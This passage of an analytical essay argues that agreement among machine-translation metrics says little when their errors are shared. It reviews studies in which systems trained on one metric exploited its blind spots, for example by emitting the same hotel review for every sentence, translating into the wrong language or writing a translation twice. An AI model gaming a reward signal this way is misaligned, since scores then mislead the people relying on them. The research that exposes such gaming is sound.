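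Collecting more ratings does not help if the raters share a bias and the metrics have learned it from them. Suppose raters score fluent mistranslations 10 points too high, and two metrics trained on such ratings do the same. Subtracting the human score then cancels the error, and both metrics appear to be correct. The bias does not show up in the residuals or the partial correlation, or in phi if human ratings define failure. Detecting it requires a different standard of truth, such as more careful annotation by professional translators or translations with deliberately inserted mistakes.

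## Why agreement between metrics does not show that they are robust

Inferring quality or robustness from agreement between metrics requires the metrics' errors to be independent given true quality. In other words, among equally good translations, an inflated score from one metric must not make an inflated score from another more likely. This assumption usually goes unstated. A developer relies on it when concluding that a new translation system is better than the old one because it scores higher on COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, and three metrics seem unlikely to make the same mistake. A developer who trained the system on COMET also relies on it when concluding that COMET is robust because scores on the other metrics also rose.

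### What three passing scores are worth

Suppose a metric either passes or fails each text. It passes every sound text and 20% of flawed ones. A pass is then 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely for a sound text as for a flawed one, so it multiplies the odds that the text is sound by 5. If three such metrics err independently, all three pass a flawed text with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so three passes multiply the odds by 1/0.008 = 125. Someone who started at even odds should then be 99% confident that the text is sound.

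*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the hypothesis is true. Sound texts always pass in this example, so multiplying 5 × 5 × 5 is valid only if the metrics err independently on flawed texts.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points come from one common blind spot. In 15% of flawed texts the error is of a kind that none of the metrics penalises, so all three pass. On the remaining 85%, each metric passes independently with probability $q$. Its overall rate is still 20%, so $0.15+0.85q=0.20$ and $q$ is about 0.059. Then

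$$P(\text{three passes}\mid\text{flawed})=0.15+0.85\,q^3\approx 0.150$$

and the ratio is about 6.7 to 1. Starting from even odds, three passes now justify 87% confidence, compared with 83% for a single pass. The table shows how the ratio depends on the size of the blind spot when each metric's own accuracy stays the same.

| Flawed texts in the common blind spot | Phi between two metrics on flawed texts | Ratio, one pass | Ratio, three passes | Limit for any number of passes |
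|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 125 | none |
| 2% | 0.08 | 5 | 38 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 15% | 0.71 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Even a phi of 0.08 removes more than two-thirds of the evidence that three independent metrics would provide. Three independent metrics would all pass only 8 of every 1,000 flawed texts, so a shared blind spot that covers 20 of every 1,000 accounts for most of the flawed texts that all three pass.

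### Selecting on one metric and checking with another

Developers know that a metric overstates the quality of outputs chosen to please it, so they often evaluate the system with a held-out metric. The variance model shows how well this works, with the same variances as before (1 for quality, 0.5 for the shared error and 0.25 for each metric's own error) and normal distributions. If selection raises the average score on the first metric by $\Delta M_1$, the expected changes in quality and in the held-out score are

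$$\Delta Q=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}\,\Delta M_1,\qquad \Delta M_2=\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}\,\Delta M_1$$

so the held-out metric exaggerates the real gain by a factor of $1+\sigma_S^2/\sigma_Q^2$, which is 1.5 here.

For example, keeping the best of 16 candidates according to the first metric raises that metric by 2.34 on average, the held-out metric by 2.00, and quality by only 1.33. A developer who compares the two metrics sees a gap of 0.33 and may conclude that the selection exploited the first metric only slightly, but that metric overstates the gain in quality by 1.00. Four more held-out metrics with the same shared error would also rise by 2.00 each, and their agreement would make the wrong figure look reliable. With no shared error, the held-out metric's rise would match the gain in quality on average.

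The exaggeration grows when the candidates are of similar quality, as they may well be when one strong system produces them all. If the variance of quality falls to 0.1 and the errors stay the same, the held-out metric rises by six times the real gain. These calculations also assume that the candidates come from a fixed population, which training can change.

### Disagreement and agreement

If two metrics meant to measure overall quality rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, and the differences are too large to be noise, at least one metric is wrong about which system is better. The disagreement gives the researcher a reason to investigate, though it does not identify the faulty metric. When the metrics agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and their scores alone do not show which.

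The algebra is simple. Subtracting one metric's score from the other's gives

$$M_1-M_2=(Q+S+E_1)-(Q+S+E_2)=E_1-E_2$$

so the shared error cancels along with the quality. Correlations between scores reflect both but cannot separate them, and a hundred more metrics with the same shared error would not change that. Yan and colleagues concede the same point about their own method, which finds a flaw in one metric only if some other metric lacks it.

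### Shared methods and shared assumptions

Psychologists faced this problem when validating tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it, so two tests can agree because they use the same method. They called agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different methods validity. By that standard, a high correlation between two XLM-R metrics trained on the same ratings is mostly evidence of reliability.

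To separate trait from method, they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured animals' drives with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting (0.83 and 0.92). But hunger in the wheel correlated with hunger in the box at only 0.48. A researcher with only the wheel data could have concluded that the two drives were closely related, when much of the correlation came from the apparatus.

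Borgatta's study of behaviour in groups shows that agreement can fall when the methods are less alike. He observed people in two settings and also gave them a projective test, in which they made up conversations for pictures of groups. The two sets of observations agreed very well with each other but much less with the projective test. Even for giving orientation, the behaviour with the best results, the test correlated at only 0.35 and 0.33 with the observations. Campbell and Fiske found these lower figures more interesting because the methods were more independent. They also complained that most published studies reported only fragments of the full table, such as one trait measured by two methods, which hid how strong the effects of method were. A comparison of two translation metrics that each return one overall score has the same limitation, because it also covers only one trait and two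 methods.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) extended the argument from tests to theories. He calls a result robust if several independent methods or models all lead to it. (Here "robust" describes a result, whereas a robust metric is one whose high scores still mean something after optimisation.) He justifies this with the same arithmetic as for the three passes. If $m$ independent methods each fail with probability $p_0$, all of them fail with probability $p_0^m$. But he warns that robustness is illusory when the methods only seem independent, and that even the best investigators can miss this for a long time.

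His main case is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups as well as on individuals. Twelve mathematical models, built by biologists with different views on the question, almost all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade ran an experiment with flour beetles in which group selection was strong enough to overpower individual selection. Wade went back to the models and found five widely shared assumptions, all unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model included at least three of the five assumptions, so any two models had at least one in common.

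Wimsatt doubts that this was a coincidence and attributes the assumptions to simplifying habits the biologists shared, such as thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals. Metrics can come to share a backbone in much the same way, because developers choose it for convenience and by precedent, not to make a claim about translation. An experiment on beetles revealed the biologists' error, whereas a thirteenth model built with the same habits would probably have agreed with the other twelve.

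### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson tested the independence premise directly with their 27 student programs, which failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would have. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the programs, and each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Each got a different set so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The main test used a million cases, and a program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

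Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

Knight and Leveson also describe pairs of programs that engineers were already using. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a large enough difference between their outputs disconnected the system. In a Swedish railway system, a difference turned the signals red. These designs act on disagreement, which shows that something is wrong. But some engineers proposed to test software by running two versions and accepting any output on which the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments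 had judged correctness this way, so they could have missed any error common to both versions.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One explanation they consider is that ordinary testing catches the unusual faults and misses the common ones. Something similar could happen with metrics, because developers may notice and correct a flaw that makes their metric disagree with the rest, but a blind spot that all the metrics share causes no disagreement.

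The experiment was limited to one short program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Some advocates of redundant programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed the work. A recent replication is a better answer. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs, written in three programming languages by several companies' models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to compute the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them.

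### How much agreement is still worth

Agreement between metrics still has some value. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. When Ron and colleagues had every possible trio of their programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting corrected errors that only one program in a trio made, but not errors that two of them shared. Averaging several metrics should help in the same limited way.

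Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources differ in something that affects their errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems, then let groups of five programs vote. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently when groups mixed models, and 24% when all five programs came from a single model. Mixing prompts made almost no difference (44% against 42%), so variety does not help in itself. Kim and colleagues found, among more than 350 language models, that sharing an architecture or provider made errors more correlated, but that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

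Suppose we replace one of the three metrics with the 15% blind spot in the likelihood example by an equally accurate metric whose errors are independent of the others'. Three passes then favour "sound" by 33 to 1 instead of 6.7 to 1. A much cruder independent metric, which passes 80% of sound texts and 50% of flawed ones, would still raise the ratio to about 10 to 1. This supports keeping a lexical metric such as chrF in the set, despite its weaker correlation with human ratings, as long as its errors are unrelated to those of the neural metrics.

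Complete independence may be too much to ask. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach points out that scientists rarely have it, even in their most celebrated arguments from agreement. The botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water, then saw the same motion with other pollens, other organic matter and finally inorganic particles. These experiments had much in common, so a fault in one could easily have affected the rest. But the experiment with inorganic particles ruled out the idea that something in living matter caused the motion, which testing another species of pollen could not have done. Schupbach favours the view that a new method adds support to the extent that it can eliminate a rival explanation.

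If COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 both score one system above another, a fault specific to XLM-R is a less likely explanation, because BLEURT-20 has a different backbone. A bias in the WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 remains just as likely, because both metrics were trained on them. Agreement between COMET-22 and a second XLM-R metric trained on those ratings would rule out neither explanation.

Philosophers still disagree about how much such arguments can show. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contends that one influential defence of agreement between theoretical models relies on an unfeasible kind of independence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts the criticism but replies that agreement can still raise confidence somewhat without independence. High confidence, on this account, requires showing that every false assumption is independent of the others.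 Similarly, in the likelihood example, going from 5 to 6.7 is a real increase, but claiming 125 would require evidence about joint errors.

That evidence can be gathered for metrics. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, but metrics fail far more often. Given 1,000 texts that people have found to be flawed, three metrics like those in the example would all pass about 8 if they were independent and about 150 if they shared the 15% blind spot. Any components the metrics share need to be examined separately. Stegenga and Menon note that a shared assumption does no harm if it is extremely well established, as wave optics is for microscopes. Nobody has established anything comparable about how XLM-R represents rare names or numbers.

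The flawed texts used to test the metrics must also come from the system under evaluation, after any optimisation. Suppose that training on one metric raises the proportion of flawed texts in the common blind spot from 15% to 60%. A sound text is then only 1.7 times as likely as a flawed one to pass all three metrics. Because the metrics themselves have not changed, a test on ordinary translations would still give a ratio of 6.7.

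## Training a translation system on one metric and watching the others

Yan and colleagues searched for blind spots by training translation systems on one metric at a time and tracking the scores of the others. The experiment exposed severe faults in two metrics and is the basis of their claim about shared pretrained models.

### How minimum risk training uses a metric

Minimum risk training (MRT) lowers a system's expected loss over its candidate translations. For one source sentence $x$, let $\Delta_k$ be the loss of candidate $k$, for example 1 minus its metric score, and let $q_k$ be the system's probability for that candidate divided by the total for all the candidates. The risk is then

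$$R=\sum_k q_k\,\Delta_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{P(\hat y_k\mid x)}{\sum_j P(\hat y_j\mid x)}$$

The metric stays fixed, so the system can lower the risk only by shifting probability from some candidates to others. Differentiating gives the direction of the shift:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \log P(\hat y_k\mid x)}=q_k\,(\Delta_k-R)$$

Training moves against this gradient. A candidate becomes more probable if its loss is below the current average and less probable if it is above. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and metric scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. Their losses are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, and the risk is 0.21. The gradients are −0.005, 0.027 and −0.022, so training mainly moves probability from the second candidate to the third.

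The reference affects this calculation only through the metric's score. If an unrelated sentence gets onto the list and the metric scores it highly, training makes it more probable. It may then appear on the lists for other source sentences, and training will reinforce it again.

### The experiment and its English–German results

Yan and colleagues studied translation in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. For each of the six directions, they first trained a Transformer-base model, a small translation network with six encoder and six decoder layers, on between 1.3 and 4.3 million sentence pairs. They then used MRT to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each of BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT-20, COMET and two versions of UniTE, one with the source sentence as input and one without. For each source sentence, MRT used twelve candidate translations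 generated by beam search, which extends the most probable partial translations word by word. From each run, they kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the metric used for training.

The table gives the percentage change in each metric from English into German, compared with the system before MRT.

| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, source and reference |
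|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| BARTScore | −100.0 | −176.8 | 92.2 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −397.1 | −385.8 |
| BLEURT | −100.0 | −107.5 | −20.3 | 15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 | −408.7 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | 1.7 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| UniTE, reference only | −31.7 | −11.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
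| UniTE, source and reference | −39.1 | −15.3 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −4.3 | 22.0 | 21.7 |

Training on COMET raised COMET by 13.4% and UniTE by about 10%. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15.0% but lowered every other metric, including BERTScore by 107% and COMET by 435%. Falls of more than 100% are possible because these scores can be negative. COMET started at roughly 0.48, so a fall of 435% took it to about −1.6. The BLEU row is all zeros because the first stage of training had already selected the system by BLEU, and MRT could not improve on it.

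Percentages in different columns are not comparable because the metrics have different zero points. A 1.7% rise in BLEURT is not necessarily a smaller improvement than a 13.4% rise in COMET. The rows also differ in training time. COMET peaked after 550 steps and BLEURT after 5,750, so the BLEURT system had about ten times as long to degrade. Translations into English did not collapse, and BLEURT peaked within 550 steps in all of those cases.

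### A hotel review for every sentence

The system trained on BLEURT had stopped translating and tended to produce a garbled German hotel review whatever the English sentence was. The review began "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "the hotel's location was basically excellent"), then praised the staff, and then praised the location and the staff again. One version appeared 689 times in the 3,003 test translations, and another, which differed only in a capital letter and minor punctuation, appeared 386 times.

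This text scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for everlasting sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal adversarial translation because it scores well against any reference. The average BLEURT score had risen, so the hotel reviews scored higher than the system's real translations.

A German-to-English system trained to maximize BARTScore often output "Mallorca!" over and over. When the researchers changed the metric to measure how probable the reference was given the candidate, training instead produced universal suffixes, which could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

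Yan and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is bias in the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation system could easily produce one. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalise such sentences because its own training data derive from translation corpora, and because its synthetic examples may amplify the noise in them. The second explanation, for BARTScore, is the metric's design, which favours repeated simple words because they are easy to generate.

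The first explanation accounts better for the translation system's behaviour than for BLEURT's. BLEURT also failed on English-to-Chinese translation, where the system had been trained on a different corpus. BLEURT scores rose by 29% there, while COMET scores fell by 349%. Hotel reviews may explain which sentence the German system came to produce, but something else must explain why BLEURT failed in both languages. Retraining BLEURT without the suspect data or changing its pretrained model would have tested the explanation, but the study did neither.

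### Do metrics with the same pretrained model move together?

Yan and colleagues base their claim about backbones on correlations between metrics during these runs. For translation into English, they found the strongest correlations between BERTScore and BLEURT and between COMET and UniTE, and they attribute each to a shared pretrained model. For translation out of English, they report a Pearson correlation of 0.82 between BERTScore and BLEURT, which they say was weakened by BLEURT's faults. They do not say whether they computed the correlations over checkpoints, final results or something else, which matters a good deal when a few runs end in collapse.

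The first pair is poor evidence because BERTScore and BLEURT-20 have different pretrained models. The results for individual translation directions also don't support a special link between them. The next table shows the percentage changes after training on BLEURT and after training on COMET, with UniTE in its reference-only form.

| Direction | BLEURT training: BERTScore | BLEURT training: COMET | BLEURT training: UniTE | COMET training: BERTScore | COMET training: BLEURT | COMET training: UniTE |
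|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Chinese to English | −0.8 | 12.0 | 18.7 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 16.5 |
| Finnish to English | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| English to German | −107.5 | −435.0 | −423.1 | −3.0 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| English to Chinese | −95.1 | −349.4 | −465.7 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| English to Finnish | −21.4 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −2.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

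Training on BLEURT lowered BERTScore in all six translation directions. In the directions into English, where no run collapsed, it raised COMET and UniTE. Training on COMET raised BLEURT and lowered BERTScore in all six directions. BLEURT therefore moved with COMET and UniTE, which use a different pretrained model but, like BLEURT, were trained to predict human ratings. Early in the English–German run on BLEURT, before the collapse, these three metrics also improved together while BLEU and BERTScore fell.

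The published tables also give the final changes for 42 runs, seven in each direction, which is enough for a rough check on the correlations. The table below shows how those changes correlate across runs, first for all runs and then without the runs that trained on BARTScore.

| Pair | Into English, all runs | Into English, without BARTScore runs | Out of English, all runs | Out of English, without BARTScore runs |
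|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and BLEURT | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.73 | −0.90 |
| COMET and UniTE | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BLEURT and COMET | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.89 |
| BERTScore and COMET | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With all runs included, every pair of metrics looks closely related for translation into English. Training on BARTScore ruined the translations and lowered the scores on all the other metrics. Agreement on such a large drop in quality is almost no evidence of shared error. Without those runs, the correlation between BERTScore and BLEURT drops to 0.45 for translation into English. It becomes strongly negative for translation out of English, where a few collapsed BLEURT runs largely determine it. These figures are crude because they pool percentages from different languages, and they may not match the calculation that Yan and colleagues made. But they show how a correlation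 like 0.82 could arise between two metrics with quite different blind spots.

COMET and UniTE stay close in every column. Their shared XLM-R backbone may contribute, but they also have the same training objective and much the same kind of data. BLEURT and COMET share the objective and the rating source but not the backbone, and they correlate at 0.68 into English, compared with 0.84 for COMET and UniTE. The shared backbone could explain this gap, but so equally could the data preparation and code that UniTE took over from COMET.

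COMET and UniTE do not always move together either. Training an English-to-German system on UniTE with source input raised its UniTE score by 21.7%, but lowered its COMET score by 4.3% and its BLEU score by 39.1%. Training on the reference-only version of UniTE slightly lowered COMET scores for German-to-English and Finnish-to-English translation. UniTE evidently has weaknesses that COMET does not fully share, even though both are built on the same pretrained model.

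### Preventing the collapse

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English–German system. The first mixes MRT with ordinary translation training:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{MRT}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{NLL}$$

The second term, the negative log-likelihood, penalises the system for giving the reference's tokens a low probability. A system that outputs hotel reviews assigns the references a low probability, so this term becomes large even if BLEURT scores the reviews highly. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEURT, COMET and UniTE scores improved while BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same.

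The other remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore prevented the collapse and raised the COMET and UniTE scores. Training on BLEURT and COMET also prevented the collapse, and raised both scores by about 14.5%. To check for repeated output, the researchers computed the entropy of the translations, $-\sum_s f_s\log_2 f_s$, where $f_s$ is the share of the output that consists of sentence $s$. The references had an entropy of 11.55, which is the maximum for 3,003 sentences and means that no two were the same. The system trained only on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Both systems trained on two metrics had an entropy of 11.55.

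The success of training on BLEURT and BERTScore together is further evidence against a shared fault. If BERTScore had also scored the hotel review highly, adding it to the reward would have done little to discourage the review. The entropy figure is a narrow test, though, because it detects only exact repetition. A system that wrote a slightly different hotel review for each source sentence would also score 11.55.

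The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the rises in COMET and UniTE scores reflected better translations. Yan and colleagues suggest that these two metrics may be more robust because the other metrics changed smoothly when the system was trained on either of them. But they concede that their method cannot find defects common to all the metrics. They add that beam search has known biases and that other ways of generating candidates might have changed the results. For instance, a blind spot would go undetected if beam search never produced a sentence that exposed it.

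### Reinforcement learning on newer metrics

Since 2025, researchers have repeated this kind of training with larger models and newer metrics, mostly to improve translation and not to study the metrics. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The system samples several translations of a sentence and receives a reward $r_i$ for each. Training then makes a translation more or less probable according to its advantage,

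$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

As in MRT, a translation gains probability if it beats the average of its group, and the reward decides what counts as better.

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with three rewards: BLEU, CometKiwi and the sum of the two. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

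| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU and CometKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training with CometKiwi as the reward raised CometKiwi scores by 8.7 points and xCOMET scores by 9.5, but lowered BLEU by 8.1. The resulting system outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both neural metrics. Feng and colleagues describe xCOMET as an independent evaluation, but the versions of the two metrics they used come from the same developers, share the XLM-R XL backbone and were trained on WMT ratings. The rise in xCOMET could therefore reflect better translations, an error that the two metrics share, or both.

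The drop in BLEU isn't conclusive, because BLEU also penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. But the results with the combined reward suggest that quality didn't require a lower BLEU score. From Chinese into English, the combined reward produced an xCOMET score of 86.2 and a BLEU score of 24.0, compared with 86.1 and 16.6 for CometKiwi alone. Dropping BLEU from the reward raised the CometKiwi score but didn't improve even xCOMET, a closely related metric.

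*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in systems trained to translate documents with XML markup. Using chrF as the reward raised COMET more than using BLEU, another lexical metric. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the reward.

Some researchers have tried to work around the problem of related metrics. *CRPO* (2025) uses preference optimisation, which trains a system on pairs of translations to favour the better one in each pair. The preferences came from COMET metrics. Because results on other COMET metrics might simply track the reward, the paper also reports BLEURT-20. This is a reasonable check for faults specific to COMET's backbone, though BLEURT-20, like COMET, was trained on WMT ratings.

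Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, are less consistent. They trained NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, using as the reward the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar the source and translation are. They present COMET-22 as fully independent validation in the text, but say in the caption to their main results that it shares architectural lineage with CometKiwi. They also argue that the two metrics in the reward are not redundant because their scores correlate at only 0.53, but that correlation doesn't show whether their errors overlap.

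The study is useful because it includes a small human test, in which annotators compared 50 translations per language from before and after training without knowing which was which. For Traditional Chinese, where every metric had risen sharply, they preferred the trained system in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Bengali, chrF++ had risen by 2.0 points, COMET-22 by 0.004 and BERTScore by 0.006, but the annotators showed no significant preference. Fifty comparisons could easily miss a small improvement, so the metrics may still have been right, but the result shows that three metrics can rise together when the difference is too small for such a test to detect.

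### Failures across different backbones

Metrics can share blind spots even when their backbones differ, so checking one metric with another that has a different backbone may not expose them. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Mending the Holes* where this check worked badly. They trained LLaMAX, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters, on MetricX-24 (mT5 backbone) without references, and checked the results with xCOMET (XLM-R backbone).

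When MetricX was the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. xCOMET also gave high scores to output in the wrong language. In one example, the system translated a sentence about gymnastics into Korean instead of Chinese. xCOMET gave the translation 97.9 out of 100, and MetricX gave it −2.4 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. Liu and colleagues therefore added a language identifier to the reward, and in the evaluation they gave wrong-language output the lowest possible score on both metrics.

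The system then started adding material that was not in the source. Its translations averaged 79 tokens, and the references 62. To discourage this, the researchers rewarded translations whose words matched words in the source, and varied the reward's weight from 0 to 25. The next table gives results for three of the weights. Its lexical metric, spBLEU, is a version of BLEU whose tokeniser covers many languages.

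| Weight on word matching | spBLEU | MetricX (0 is best) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | −4.4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 18.3 | −4.8 | 74.0 |
| 20 | 19.7 | −5.3 | 72.5 |

MetricX was part of the reward, so its higher score for the system trained without word matching is unsurprising. xCOMET was not used in training, yet it scores that system and the one with weight 5 almost equally, although their spBLEU scores differ by more than 5 points. It also scores both above the system with weight 20, which Liu and colleagues chose as their final system. If spBLEU correctly penalises the added material, two metrics with different backbones share a blind spot for it.

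That conclusion rests on spBLEU, output length and the examples, because annotators did not compare these three systems. They compared the final system with the original LLaMAX. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the final system in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

MetricX and xCOMET have enough else in common to explain a joint failure. Both learned from WMT ratings, and both accept a translation with or without a reference. Liu and colleagues blame the optional reference for a further fault. A small Qwen2.5 model trained on MetricX learned to write its translation twice, with a label in between. It did this in every case, although larger models did not. They argue that both metrics treat the repetition as a reference that matches the translation perfectly. The fault comes from training such metrics to read several inputs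 as one sequence, so changing the backbone would not obviously remove it.

A judge with a different origin can sometimes reveal problems that the reward misses. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that could tell GPT-4o's subtitle translations from a weaker model's with 99.5% accuracy. They then trained the weaker model on this reward. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations rose at first and then fell. Some translations contained text with no counterpart in the source. GPT-4o is an imperfect check here because it also wrote the translations that the reward model learned to prefer.

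### Human ratings after training on several metrics

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) reports the largest human evaluation in this group. The team fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 on translations selected with the help of MetricX, then applied reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards, including MetricX, chrF and a Gemma-based model that marks individual errors. For the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, the average MetricX score for translation from English into 55 languages improved from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better). COMET-22, which was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The team takes this as evidence that the improvement carries over to metrics they had not optimised.

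Professional translators then used MQM to mark errors in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma was better than Gemma 3 in seven of them, so a large part of the improvement was real. From English into German, however, TranslateGemma received 2.3 error points and Gemma 3 received 2.2, which the team regards as a tie. The MetricX score for the same pair had improved from 1.63 to 1.19. From Japanese into English, TranslateGemma was worse, with 13.4 points against 11.6. The team traced this to mistranslated names; other kinds of error had become less common. Averaged over the ten pairs, the human error score fell by 9%, compared with 24% for MetricX. The comparison is only approximate because the human and automatic evaluations used different texts and mostly different languages.

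Names are a known weak point of COMET, but the report gives no automatic scores for Japanese into English, so it isn't clear whether COMET-22 or MetricX would have missed the decline. The errors also can't be traced to one metric because the rewards were mixed. A cleaner test would train on a single metric, score the output with related and unrelated metrics, and have people rate the same output. Such data are scarce. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), which studies how using a metric to filter training data or choose translations distorts later evaluation, leaves preference optimisation to future work and points to a lack of the human ratings needed to study it.

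## Choosing translations with one metric and checking them with others and with people

A developer can also exploit a metric without training anything, by generating many translations of a sentence and keeping the one that scores best. The candidates all come from the unchanged system, so selection cannot turn every output into a hotel review. Selection is also easy to repeat with different metrics on the same candidates, so researchers have run the full test for selection but not for training. In this test, one metric chooses the output, other metrics score it and people rate it.

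### How the selection works

Let $H$ be the sampled candidates, $Y$ the pseudo-references (the samples that serve as references) and $u$ the utility metric, which is the metric used for selection. MBR decoding then picks

$$\hat h=\arg\max_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}u(h,y)$$

The same samples often fill both roles. The method assumes that a translation close to most of the others is probably a good one.

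Suppose a system translates a German sentence about a nine o'clock train in three ways: "The train leaves at 9" (A), "The train departs at 9 o'clock" (B) and "The train leaves at 8 o'clock" (C). A metric that hardly penalises a wrong digit might give these scores:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
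| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

MBR decoding picks C, which has the wrong time, because its wording is between that of the other two. If the metric subtracted 0.30 whenever the times differed, the averages would be 0.75, 0.73 and 0.68, and MBR decoding would pick A. Using COMET for MBR decoding first showed researchers that it penalizes wrong numbers and names too little.

QE reranking needs no pseudo-references, so it takes only 128 scores for 128 samples, whereas MBR decoding takes 128 × 128 = 16,384.

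### Seventeen metrics on the same candidates

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran the fullest test, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, to translate test sentences in 14 language pairs. Ten pairs were from English into languages such as Hausa, Hindi and Hungarian, and the other four were English to and from German and Chinese. For each source sentence they drew 128 samples by epsilon sampling, which chooses each next token at random after discarding the very improbable ones. They then selected translations with 17 metrics, twelve by MBR decoding and five by QE reranking. Three of the 17 were COMET variants for African or Indian languages, used only for those languages. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

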